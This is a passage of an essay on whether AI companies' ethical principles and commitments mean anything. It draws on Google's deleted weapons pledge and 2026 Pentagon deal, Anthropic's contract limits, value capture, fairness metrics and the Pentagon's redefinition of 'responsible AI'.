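In July 2023 seven AI companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and labelling AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company takes steps to protect children. They looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

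The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple scored lowest, with 13%, although Apple had less than six months to act. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, which a thief could use to run a copy of the model. They averaged 17% there, or about 8 passes out of a possible 48, and 11 of the 16 companies had no passes.

A low score doesn't always mean that a company broke its promise. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and describing defences against theft in detail might help thieves. Some of the companies largely don't build their own models, so they have few weights to protect. Companies may also describe their own conduct too favourably, and Wang and colleagues used no outside sources. The scores therefore measure how much evidence companies have published that they kept their word.

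Some of the promises also covered less than they seemed to. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any that companies had already released. Under a literal reading, a company that stayed just behind the leaders had promised very little about its models. The version that companies signed in September fixed this by comparing each new model with the same company's previous best.

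High scores don't show that the promises changed anything, because OpenAI might have tested its models even if the White House hadn't asked. Fariss faced the same problem with human rights treaties. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, partly to show what they did differently because of it. Newer trackers don't solve the problem. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which no company scored above a C+ in 2025, grades companies on what they do, whatever their reasons.

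### Useless, or ahead of practice?

Luke Munn, in *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* (2022), argues that AI principles are meaningless, because people who agree that AI should be fair disagree about what fairness is; isolated, because engineers study and work in places that largely ignore ethics; and toothless, because a company that breaks them suffers no consequences. He adds that they do harm by using up money and effort that could go into auditing AI systems or challenging wider injustice. By implication, a principle might succeed if it were precise, if engineers' teachers and employers took it seriously, and if somebody could penalise companies for breaking it.

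Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen are more hopeful. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), a paper on corporate social responsibility, they argue that a gap between a company's words and its conduct isn't necessarily bad. Like Austin, they treat speaking as a way of acting, and they think announcing an ideal can start to change the organisation that announces it. Suppose a shipping company announces that it will stop polluting harbours before it knows how. The announcement gives its engineers a goal and its critics a promise to quote. If companies could talk only about what they had already achieved, they would probably aim lower.

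On this theory, an announcement should work best when people inside and outside the company expect the company to live up to its words and are free to say when it hasn't. It should fail when managers treat the announcement itself as the achievement, as in the universities Ahmed studied.

The two positions are partly compatible, since Christensen and colleagues claim only that ideals *can* bring practice closer to them. The main disagreement is over whether this can happen without penalties. Google is a good test because its staff were unusually willing to complain and nobody outside the company could enforce its pledge.

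### Google's pledge on weapons

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the laboratory's co-founder Demis Hassabis got it to promise that DeepMind's AI would never be used for military or weapons purposes, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025). The rest of Google had no such rule, and by 2018 it was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against the project and several resigned. Google let the contract expire, and Palantir, a data analysis company, took over the work, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*.

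That June, Google published AI principles with a list of "Applications we will not pursue". The list included weapons whose main purpose is "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Why I left Google DeepMind*). Google said it would still work with armed forces on other things, such as cybersecurity and training.

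The pledge seems to have had some effect. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the certifications the contract required, so it may have had little chance of winning anyway.

In March 2019 Google announced a council of outside experts to advise it on difficult questions about AI. More than 2,000 employees objected to one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member resigned, and Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it. Employee protest had earlier produced Google's principles, and now it helped end an attempt at outside scrutiny. The council could only have given advice, but without it Google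 remained the only judge of whether it was keeping its pledge.

Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud computing contract in December 2022. In February 2025 it removed the passage in its AI principles that excluded weapons and surveillance, citing "a global competition taking place for AI ...".

Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) reported that Hassabis, who had co-written the announcement, said days later that "our values and our intent has not changed". That April he told Perrigo, "Nothing's changed about our principles." He said the fundamental principle had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risks. In his view, the world had become more dangerous, democratic values might not win, and anyone could now download fairly good AI models.

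Turner, who was a research scientist at DeepMind, replies that deciding each case as it arises isn't a principle. This is too strong, because a utilitarian who weighs up every case is following a principle. But a rule to weigh things up and a pledge not to do certain things are different speech acts. By publishing its list, Google had told people which decisions it had already made. An employee could object to a weapons project just by pointing to the list. Without it, she would have to show that Google had misjudged the project's benefits, even though she might not know what the project was. So Hassabis may have been right that Google still weighed harms, but it was wrong to say that nothing had changed.

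This is a problem for the theory of aspirational talk. Christensen and colleagues hope that a company whose conduct falls short of its words will improve its conduct, but the company can change the words instead. Unlike Searle's shopper, who got his list from his wife, Google wrote its own principles and could revise them.

The episode supports Munn's claim that principles are toothless, since nobody could penalise Google for withdrawing the pledge. But this pledge is harder to call meaningless, because Google would have had little reason to delete a pledge that ruled nothing out.

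### The 2026 agreement

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts that allowed "any lawful use" of their models. Google at first pushed for terms banning domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to the OECD's *Google Negotiates Pentagon Deal for Gemini AI with Safeguards* (2026).

On 27 April, about 600 Google employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work. They wrote that harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". The next day, Google confirmed that it had signed an agreement with the Pentagon. The agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". It also denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making",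 according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

In a passage of the agreement that PYMNTS quotes, the parties do agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" either domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, unless people exercise "appropriate" oversight and control. This wording expresses an intention and a shared opinion about what ought to happen, but a lawyer who wanted to impose a duty would normally write "shall not". Even a binding version would allow mass surveillance with appropriate oversight, and the passage doesn't define "appropriate".

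Turner made much the same complaint in public, calling the passage "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" (Axios, *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). Christensen and colleagues use "aspirational" as praise, but they assume that the speaker wants to live up to the words and that critics can see whether it does. Neither condition is assured here, because the Pentagon had insisted on keeping every lawful use open and Google can't see what officials ask Gemini to do on networks cut off from the internet. PYMNTS reports that Google must also adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

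A Google spokesperson said the company remained "committed to the private and public sector consensus" that nobody should use AI for these purposes without appropriate human oversight. This endorses a view about what people in general should not do, which is much harder for Google to break than its 2018 statement of what it would not do itself.

However, Google hadn't given up every limit. In February 2026 it had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, although it was doing well in the contest. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but records that Bloomberg reviewed show that the decision followed an internal ethics review, The Next Web reports. The company had deleted its pledge a year earlier, so its staff could still turn down a weapons project without a published rule against it. But they could do so only because they knew what the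 project was for, and an agreement that covers any lawful purpose gives them no specific use to review.

### Why the staff won in 2018 and lost in 2026

The table sets the two appeals side by side.

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What staff asked for | An end to one contract | No classified work of any kind |
| Signatures | About 4,000 | About 600 |
| Google's published rule on weapons | None yet | Deleted the year before |
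| Money at stake directly | A few million dollars | Not public |
| Rivals | Palantir took over the work | OpenAI and xAI had already signed |
| What Google did | Let the contract expire and published a pledge | Signed |

The Google staff who campaigned against Project Maven in 2018 won without a published rule on weapons to quote. They could appeal only to general values such as the company's motto, "Don't Be Evil", which suggests that their numbers mattered more than the wording of any principle. The staff who signed the 2026 letter asked for more, with fewer signatures from a workforce that had roughly doubled. They also had less time. Project Maven was already running during the 2018 campaign, so managers had to decide whether to renew it while staff were watching, but the 2026 signers sent their letter only the day before Google confirmed the agreement. A third of them asked to remain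 anonymous because they feared retaliation.

The bigger change was probably in the consequences of refusing. Turning down Project Maven lost Google a small contract. By April 2026 the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing the same terms. Turner pointed out in a memo that Google had many government contracts and was facing antitrust cases, and warned that it would give in. Senior managers assured Turner that it wouldn't.

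Turner had also tried a more modest approach than the letter, a 25-page proposal with contract terms that would allow uses such as missile defence and forbid autonomous targeting without human control. A review body would advise on contracts. Managers could overrule the body, but they would have to disclose this to the company's AI staff in a yearly report, and they couldn't abolish the body without notice. Turner designed these rules so that nobody could weaken it as quietly as Google had weakened its 2018 principles. Hassabis asked him to send the proposal to two senior policy staff, but Turner never received an assessment, and Google signed about four weeks later.

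This is one participant's account, and Turner couldn't know everything that executives said to Pichai in private. But the agreement contains no binding limit on weapons or surveillance, which fits his complaint that they had little influence.

Several of these executives had also made a personal promise, which Google could not cancel by deleting its principles. In 2018 Hassabis and Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist, signed a public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. DeepMind signed it too. Turner argues that signers who think the agreement is consistent with the pledge should explain why, and that the others should either renounce the pledge or resign.

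Dean left Google that August, when Hassabis also stepped aside as DeepMind's chief executive. Turner credits Dean with honouring the pledge but admits that no public information links his departure to the agreement. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Dean told the New York Times that leaving gave him more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries. If that was his reason, his departure is consistent with the pledge but isn't evidence that the pledge influenced him.

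Others did leave because of the military work. Turner resigned after Google signed. Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director resigned over the contracts in June. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on routing electricity more efficiently, resigned in October. She had stopped work the day after Google announced the agreement, using sick leave and holiday, according to Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Liguori told the BBC that she had lost confidence in Google's loyalty to its declared values. Her colleague Andreas Kirsch, who left the same month, thought Google's oversight of military uses was inadequate. 王 (2026) includes their comments in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese report on the BBC's interviews.

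Liguori's remark suggests that some employees still used the principles to decide whether to stay. But people who resign after a contract is signed put less pressure on managers than people who threaten to resign beforehand. Turner had hoped that Dean, or a few others whom Google couldn't easily replace, would make that threat, and he thinks nobody did.

Google told the BBC that it reviews such contracts through a consistent process, which includes complying with its AI principles. This may well be true. The current principles call for human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but Google has removed its list of things it won't build, which included weapons, and this makes it easier for the company to say truthfully that it follows its principles.

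The events of 2018 had one lasting effect outside Google. In March 2026 the New York Times reported, in a passage Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Project Maven and they worried it might back out again. They were reluctant even though Google had by then deleted the pledge.

### Anthropic's two limits

In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) counts Anthropic among the companies with close ties to the military. But Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop both limits. Officials said they didn't want to do what the limits prohibited, but they refused to give a private company the final say. Anthropic kept the limits, and the Pentagon designated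 it a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously used only for foreign companies.

Turner concludes that ethics won at Anthropic and lost at Google. The form of the commitments may partly explain the difference. Anthropic's limits were terms of a contract, so the Pentagon needed Anthropic's agreement to remove them, whereas Google could delete a passage from its website without anyone's agreement. Google was also negotiating new terms after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, so the two companies didn't face quite the same choice. One refusal isn't enough to tell how Anthropic would behave under other kinds of pressure.

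Anthropic's refusal also didn't stop the Pentagon from getting what it wanted from other companies. OpenAI announced an agreement on the day of Anthropic's deadline. It said it had protected the same two limits, though some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported that on 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies, including Google, as suppliers of AI it would use on classified networks. Anthropic's principle changed its own conduct but probably had much less effect on what the military could do with AI.

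Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the Pentagon had issued parallel designations under different laws. A federal court in California sided with Anthropic on one designation, treating it as retaliation for the company's speech about its limits. On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

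On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its decision, although Congress's own words suggest that Congress had other threats in mind. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it. The court has reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018.

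The outcome matters to companies that have never worked with Anthropic. CCIA, an industry association, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the panel's ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a supply-chain risk. If the ruling stands, companies may prefer to state their limits on a website, where they can delete them, rather than in contracts that bind their customers.

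## How do moral words come to mean something else in technology?

When Google gave up its pledge not to build weapons, it deleted the pledge, and anyone could see the change by comparing the old page with the new one. A change is harder to notice when people keep a moral word but apply it to different things. The emotivist Charles Stevenson described this basic technique in 1938 and called it persuasive definition.

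### Keeping the praise

Many words both describe a thing and praise it. A persuasive definition gives such a word a new descriptive meaning but leaves its emotional force largely unchanged, as Aberdein explains in *Persuasive Definition* (1997). If it works, listeners feel about the new thing as they felt about the old one.

In Stevenson's example, two people discuss a friend. One says he lacks culture because he has had little education and misses literary allusions. The other replies that he is imaginative, sensitive and original, and so has a deeper culture than many people with better schooling. Both already admire culture, and the word is vague enough to cover anything from book learning to imagination. The second speaker uses it for the qualities the friend has, so the friend gets the admiration that goes with the word without the speaker having to argue that imagination deserves as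 much respect as education.

Aldous Huxley mocked a cruder version of this in his novel *Eyeless in Gaza*, where a character notices that brewers' trade papers are full of praise for "true temperance", which allows claret at every meal and several whiskies afterwards. People can also do the reverse and change a word's emotional force while keeping what it describes the same. Technology companies turned "disruption" from a complaint into praise.

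Aberdein points out that people don't have to be emotivists to accept this. A moral realist can also agree that words such as "culture" have a favourable tone as well as a meaning.

CNRS's *Persuasive Definition* objects that Stevenson treats only the second speaker as a persuader. The first speaker also uses a definition, the traditional one, to keep the friend out of the category of cultured people. That definition looks like plain truth only because it is old and prestigious. The rhetorician Edward Schiappa goes further and holds that every definition is political, because anyone who accepts it also accepts a way of valuing things (summarised in Macagno and Walton, *The Argumentative Structure of Persuasive Definitions*, 2008). For example, calling American measures against Cuba a "quarantine" presents them as a kind of health precaution rather than an act of war.

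Schiappa's view is close to Hu's claim about principles, and it has a similar drawback. If every definition is political, we learn nothing about a particular definition by calling it political. We would still need a way to tell the brewers' definition of temperance from a reasonable one.

### When a measure replaces a value

Stevenson described something one person does to another, though he allowed that the speaker might do it unconsciously. People in an organisation can also come to apply a word differently without anyone trying to persuade them. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls one way this happens value capture. In *Value Capture* (2024), Nguyen tells of a relative who went on a long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits to count their steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached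 their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

Value capture happens when "the simplified version" of a value "takes over," as Nguyen put it in an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026). A person or group starts with values that are rich and subtle, or still developing. In their setting, they encounter an explicit version of a value, which is usually simpler and often a number. They then adopt this version unchanged, and it comes to dominate their decisions.

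Nguyen's best evidence is a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Law schools used to have different missions, such as academic research or serving poor communities nearby, and applicants had to think about which they wanted. After a magazine began to rank the schools, most applicants tried to get into the highest-ranked one they could. Schools that stuck to an unusual mission fell in the rankings and then lost applicants and donations. Nguyen distinguishes the schools' administrators, who may have kept their values and given in to pressure, from the many students who seem to have come to care about the ranking itself.

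People can start pursuing a high score on a measure for its own sake, even when the measure's makers warn them about it. The committee behind the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, published it with a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross simplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became very keen to move up the list, although there was no reward for doing so.

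The kind most relevant to company principles is what Nguyen calls application capture. People keep describing their values in the same words, but they use a measure to decide whether they have lived up to them. An academic might sincerely say that she cares about truth and understanding, yet judge each of her papers by its citation count. In the same way, a company's managers could believe in fairness and keep the word on the website, but use a number on a dashboard to decide whether a product is fair. The result is much like that of a persuasive definition, because the word is still admired but applies to something narrower.

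A person can use a measure without being captured by it. Someone who wants to feel healthier might count steps for a few months, then ask whether she does feel healthier, and stop counting if she doesn't. She is still judging the measure by the value. Nguyen also accepts that capture can be worthwhile despite its drawbacks, because standard measures are clear, motivating and easy to share. The drawback is that these measures tend to fit particular people badly, because institutions need measures they can apply everywhere and add up.

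Nguyen is mainly concerned with how value capture affects the people whose values are captured. The problem is worse with moral words in technology, because it usually harms other people. The friends with the Fitbits mostly spoiled their own holiday, but if a bank's staff let a poor measure replace fairness, applicants miss out on loans.

### What companies do to "ethics"

In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) studied the people whose job is to turn ethics into company practice. They interviewed 17 people at large technology companies in California, nearly all of whom had some responsibility for ethics, and drew on their own fieldwork in the industry. They concluded that three sets of assumptions, which they call "logics", shape what these companies can do in the name of ethics.

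The first is meritocracy, the belief that success reflects ability and that able people can do well at anything. If it is true, a company can be ethical largely by hiring the best people. One interviewee said that every one of these companies had "really good people" trying to act well, and others stressed hiring from top schools. Engineers sometimes decided whether a possible harm was realistic, and could dismiss it if they thought it wasn't. "Ethics" then comes to mean the good judgment of individual employees. Codes and training courses are designed to improve that judgment, and when something goes wrong, people look for an employee to blame instead of a fault in the company. One engineer disagreed with the whole idea, saying, "The tech industry claims to be a meritocracy. It is not."

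Technological solutionism is the belief that social problems have technical solutions. A management consultant told the researchers that a company won't have trouble with its AI if its data is good and it has checked for fairness and bias. On this view, "ethics" is a quality of well-made products that a company can achieve with the right checklist or software. Metcalf and colleagues worry that a completed checklist creates the impression that ethics is permanently settled. The checklist also leaves out whether to build the product at all.

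Green finds a precedent in genetics. In the 1970s biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the dangers of genetic engineering. The organisers kept biological warfare and the engineering of human beings off the agenda. According to a history that Green quotes, those who attended "redefined the genetic engineering problem as a technical one". Only biologists could speak with authority about a technical problem, so the redefinition also helped them avoid outside control.

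The last is market fundamentalism, the belief that the market will reward the best products and that companies can do only what it allows. "Ethics" then means avoiding expensive mistakes. One interviewee said that ethics never makes a company money but "can save you a lot of money". A senior researcher said that colleagues wouldn't follow any ethics process that didn't seem to add value, "because they don't have to".

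Together, these assumptions lead ethics staff to look for gaps in what the company already does, so ethics becomes "that which the organization is not yet doing but is capable of doing". This rules out anything that would require the company to change how it makes money. The narrow meaning also spreads, because companies copy one another's responses to public scandals and rarely talk about products they decided not to launch.

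The interviews are good evidence of how people in these jobs talked in the late 2010s, but weaker evidence that the three logics caused the narrowing. The researchers had no comparison group, and a hospital or a newspaper might narrow "ethics" in much the same way. Some translation of moral principles into company practice is also useful. One interviewee had adapted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a guideline for refusing customers who might misuse the company's software. The guideline is narrower than the Declaration, but people who care about human rights should welcome it.

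### Fairness in numbers

Whether a model counts as "fair" can depend on the choice of measure. Suppose a lender uses a model to decide who gets a loan. In each of two equally large groups, A and B, the model approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of the people who would not. Fewer people in group B would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
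| Approved and would repay | 40 | 16 |
| Approved and would not repay | 10 | 16 |
| Total approved | 50 | 32 |
| Share of approved who repay | 80% | 50% |

The model is fair by one measure, because a reliable applicant has the same 80% chance of a loan in either group, and an unreliable one has the same 20% chance. It is unfair by another measure, because four out of five approved borrowers in group A repay, but half of those in group B default, which may hurt their finances and their chances of borrowing again.

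In both groups, the lender's model is four times as likely to approve someone who would repay as someone who wouldn't, so approval multiplies the odds of repayment by four. In group A, those odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance of repayment. In group B, they start at 1 to 4 and rise to 4 to 4, which is 50%. As long as the groups start with different odds, a model that approves reliable applicants at the same rate in both groups, and does the same for unreliable applicants, will fail the second measure unless it never approves anyone who would default.

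The lender could meet the second measure by being stricter with group B. Suppose it approved only 8 of the 20 people who would repay and 2 of the 80 who wouldn't. Then 80% of approved borrowers would repay in both groups. But a reliable applicant in group B would have only a 40% chance of a loan, half the chance of a reliable applicant in group A.

Green mentions a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into software that American courts used to predict reoffending. ProPublica found that the software wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. The company that sold the software replied that its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims could be true because they used different measures.

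A lender also has practical reasons to prefer the second measure. It learns whether the people it approved repay their loans, but never whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so its records contain much more information about the second measure than about the first. The second measure is also close to what the lender needs to know to make a profit. If its staff choose that measure for these reasons and later forget that they had a choice, application capture has happened without anyone meaning harm.

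Neither measure shows why only 20 people in group B would repay. Perhaps employers pay them less, or earlier lenders charged them so much interest that they fell behind. A campaigner who calls this unfair is using the word in its ordinary sense, but the lender could satisfy either measure without addressing her complaint. She still has reason to want the numbers, since without them she might not know that the groups differed.

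### The Pentagon's new "responsible AI"

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, redefined a moral term much more openly. According to the Department of the Air Force, a 2021 memo had set out how the Defense Department would use AI responsibly, guided by ethical principles. One principle was that AI should be "equitable", which meant taking deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias.

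On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo with a passage headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'" and subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Without defining the term, the Department of War (2026) orders officials not to use models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers, and to choose models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The memo also introduced the "any lawful use" condition that Google later accepted.

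Hegseth defined responsible AI in a speech on 12 January (date from Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, 2026). Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying, "Gone are the days of equitable AI." He said responsible AI would now mean "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws governing" the department's activities.

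Defense One (2026) reported that responsible AI was among the "blockers" that the strategy tells officials to eliminate. The memo's own list doesn't mention it, but ends with a catch-all for other policies that slow things down. Hegseth kept the term "responsible AI", so officials can still say that the department uses AI responsibly, which may well be true by the new definition. Dropping the term would have let critics say that the department no longer cared about using AI responsibly.

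The definition removes most of the difference between what is responsible and what is legal. An interviewee in Metcalf and colleagues' study described ethics as "doing the right thing when the wrong thing is possible or easy and legal". An officer who follows the new definition can still object that a lawful system is insecure or gives false answers. But if a truthful and secure system suggests targets too quickly for anyone to think about them, and the law sets no minimum time, she can't call this irresponsible in the department's sense. The change also affects suppliers such as Anthropic, whose refusal to allow fully autonomous weapons would once have been a natural example of responsible AI and is now the sort of constraint the department wants to avoid.

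Hegseth's supporters have a reasonable case. Elected politicians and courts are accountable for military policy in a way that software companies aren't, and obeying the law is a real standard. Truthfulness and security are also worth having. The department had chosen the earlier meaning too, so Hegseth didn't politicize a neutral word, and he had the authority to tell his staff how to use the term in their own documents. But, like Ohio's legislators with sentience, he could set a word's official use without settling the facts. Whether it is responsible to give people so little time depends on what is likely to happen to those they might shoot by mistake.

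The memo may also lead to value capture. It orders officials to create benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and to make them a primary criterion in buying AI. Truthfulness is a good goal, but the people who write the benchmarks will have to decide which answers count as ideological. If buyers look only at the scores, those decisions will determine what "objective" means in practice.

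### When a company uses a different word

OpenAI's public writing is a harder case because the company hardly used the word "ethics" to begin with. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo found far more talk of safety in their count of its website articles. The table shows some of their yearly figures, with "safety" and "safely" counted under "safe".

| Mentions in website articles | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
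|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Safe | 16 | 121 | 24 | 384 | 687 |
| Risk | 0 | 19 | 12 | 203 | 386 |
| Policy | 143 | 27 | 11 | 92 | 122 |

Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into talk of safety and alignment and increasingly omits the vocabulary of ethics. Their figures don't really support this. They found no mentions of ethics from 2015 to 2018, so there was very little to absorb, and the highest count is from 2024. Even that peak is misleading, because the article that used the word most was about a new compliance officer and mentioned it only in his previous job title, at Uber. The figures are also raw totals, so part of the rise in "safe" and "risk" may just mean that OpenAI was publishing more.

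The row for "policy" shows that word counts can hide a change in meaning. Most of the early mentions come from reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error, where a "policy" is the rule a system follows to choose its next action. OpenAI's use of the word in 2017 is therefore not a sign of unusual interest in government. By 2023 the word appeared more often in phrases such as "usage policy".

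Wilfley and colleagues therefore also looked at which words appeared together, which is more informative. In 2019 "safety" often appeared in the name of Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for testing AI systems. Over the next three years it appeared in phrases such as "safety incident", and by 2025 in "safety check" and "safety testing". So OpenAI increasingly used the word for procedures. This could be the start of application capture, if systems come to count as safe just because they have passed the company's tests. But a company that took safety seriously, such as a careful airline, would also write a lot about checks.

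OpenAI's researchers used the word "ethics" more when they wrote for academics. Some form of the word appears in 31 of the 180 research publications in the study, or 17%, compared with under 4% of website articles. Two of the three publications that used it most had co-authors from outside the company. This suggests that the staff chose their words to suit their readers, which makes how often they used "ethics" weak evidence of what they believed.

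A company that uses a different word isn't engaging in persuasive definition, because it hasn't redefined the old one. But its choice of word can still affect what people manage to say to it. An artist may think it unjust that a company trained a model on her paintings without paying her. If the company discusses its responsibilities only in terms of safety, her complaint will seem to be about something else, since the model could be perfectly safe. She can still call the company's conduct unjust in public, because the word has kept its meaning. An officer at the Pentagon who wants to call a lawful use of AI irresponsible is worse off, because her own department has officially defined the word in a way that excludes what she wants to say.

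### Telling capture from precision

People have to make any principle more precise before they can apply it. "Drive safely" is good advice, but the police can't enforce it consistently without rules such as a speed limit. A legislature that sets a limit of 30 miles an hour in towns has replaced part of a rich idea with a number, and few people would call this capture. Treating all precision as suspect would give companies a good excuse for principles too vague to break.

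The philosopher Keith Burgess-Jackson proposed that a redefinition is legitimate if it only settles borderline cases, and illegitimate if it excludes a case the word clearly covered or includes one it clearly didn't. By this standard a lender may choose between the two measures in the table, but it may not define fairness so that rejecting everyone of one religion counts as fair. Aberdein objects that people can create the borderline cases they need. Someone who proposes a new theory of fairness makes previously clear cases look debatable, and can then settle them as the theory requires.

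Aberdein suggests looking at how people argue for the new meaning. They should make it clear that they are redefining the word and give reasons their listeners can follow, including a reason for not using a different word. Gandhi reportedly defined victory to require that the loser not hate the winner. This excludes many clear cases of victory, but it misleads nobody, because listeners can see that he is making a point about how to fight. Hegseth also announced what he was doing, and his reason was that the old approach would "constrain and confuse" the use of AI. But he didn't explain why the result should still be called "responsible" instead of "lawful and truthful AI", which would have described it better.

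Openness matters, but it can't be the only test, because the people affected by a definition may never hear of it. Most loan applicants don't know that their lender measures fairness, let alone how. Three more questions are useful.

**Who chose the definition?** If the people who have to meet a standard also decide what it means, they can choose a meaning they already satisfy. Green describes the European Commission's expert group on AI, whose 52 members included four ethicists and many industry representatives. One of the ethicists, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, was assigned to draft "Red Lines", uses of AI that nobody should allow. Industry representatives had them removed. A definition chosen by the people who must meet it deserves a closer look, but it isn't necessarily worse, since companies sometimes choose demanding standards and outsiders sometimes choose foolish ones.

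In 1937, Stevenson proposed a test for philosophers' definitions of "good". People who understand a new definition should be "able to say all that they then want to say" by using the word in the new way. If they still need the old sense, the definition has left something out. Senator Douglas's 1857 reading of "all men" fails this test because opponents of slavery could no longer use the sentence to make their main complaint. Either of the lender's measures would also fail if it became the whole meaning of "fair". Stevenson's remedy was to give a confused word several definitions and treat only the full set as adequate. A lender could similarly publish both figures under their own names, "equal chances for reliable applicants" and "equal repayment rates", and leave people free to argue about whether its lending is fair.

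This test needs some judgment, because any definition that excludes anything will frustrate somebody. An applicant who thinks it unfair for lenders to reject anyone can no longer express his complaint that way, but this may not matter much. The test identifies which complaints a definition has made harder to express, and people still have to argue about whether those complaints were worth making.

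**Can people reopen it?** Someone who keeps proper control over her step counting asks every so often whether she feels healthier. An organisation can do the same if it sets a date for reviewing its measure, consults people outside the team that uses it, and judges it by the value it was supposed to serve. Legislatures can change a speed limit, and they usually keep a separate offence of dangerous driving, so a court can still find that a driver under the limit drove dangerously. The next secretary can easily replace the Pentagon's definition with another memo, but it is hard for anyone lower down to reopen it, because Hegseth also ordered officials to bring all the department's existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy.

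People can sometimes reopen a definition without a formal procedure. *Technology Ethics in Action*, the special issue containing Hu's article, was produced by a Harvard working group that included lawyers, computer scientists and artists, who often used the same words differently. According to the issue, members regularly stopped a speaker to ask, "What does that word mean to you?" They could do this because they met every week as equals. A rejected loan applicant would need a regulator or a court to put the same question to her lender.

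## If principles express political aims, can anyone be wrong about them?

Suppose a lender defines fairness as equal repayment rates. Its managers apply this measure consistently, but they admit to a rejected applicant that it shuts out some reliable people in poorer groups and that they prefer it because it makes money. The applicant tells them they are wrong about fairness. If a principle only expresses a political aim, it is hard to see what she could mean, because the managers also have an aim and are pursuing it competently.

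This is a problem for anyone who combines Hu's warning about capture with the strong reading of her argument, on which principles express aims and never describe anything. The objection goes like this:

1. If a principle only expresses a political aim, people can share it, oppose it or replace it, but they can't be mistaken about it.
2. A company that redefines a principle replaces one aim with another.
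3. So the company makes no mistake about the principle.
4. Critics of capture say that the company does make a mistake, and not only that they oppose it.
5. So these critics rely on a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's aims.

Hu's own wording suggests such a standard. Hu writes of attempts to "pervert ethical language for business purposes", and people can pervert such language only if it has a proper use.

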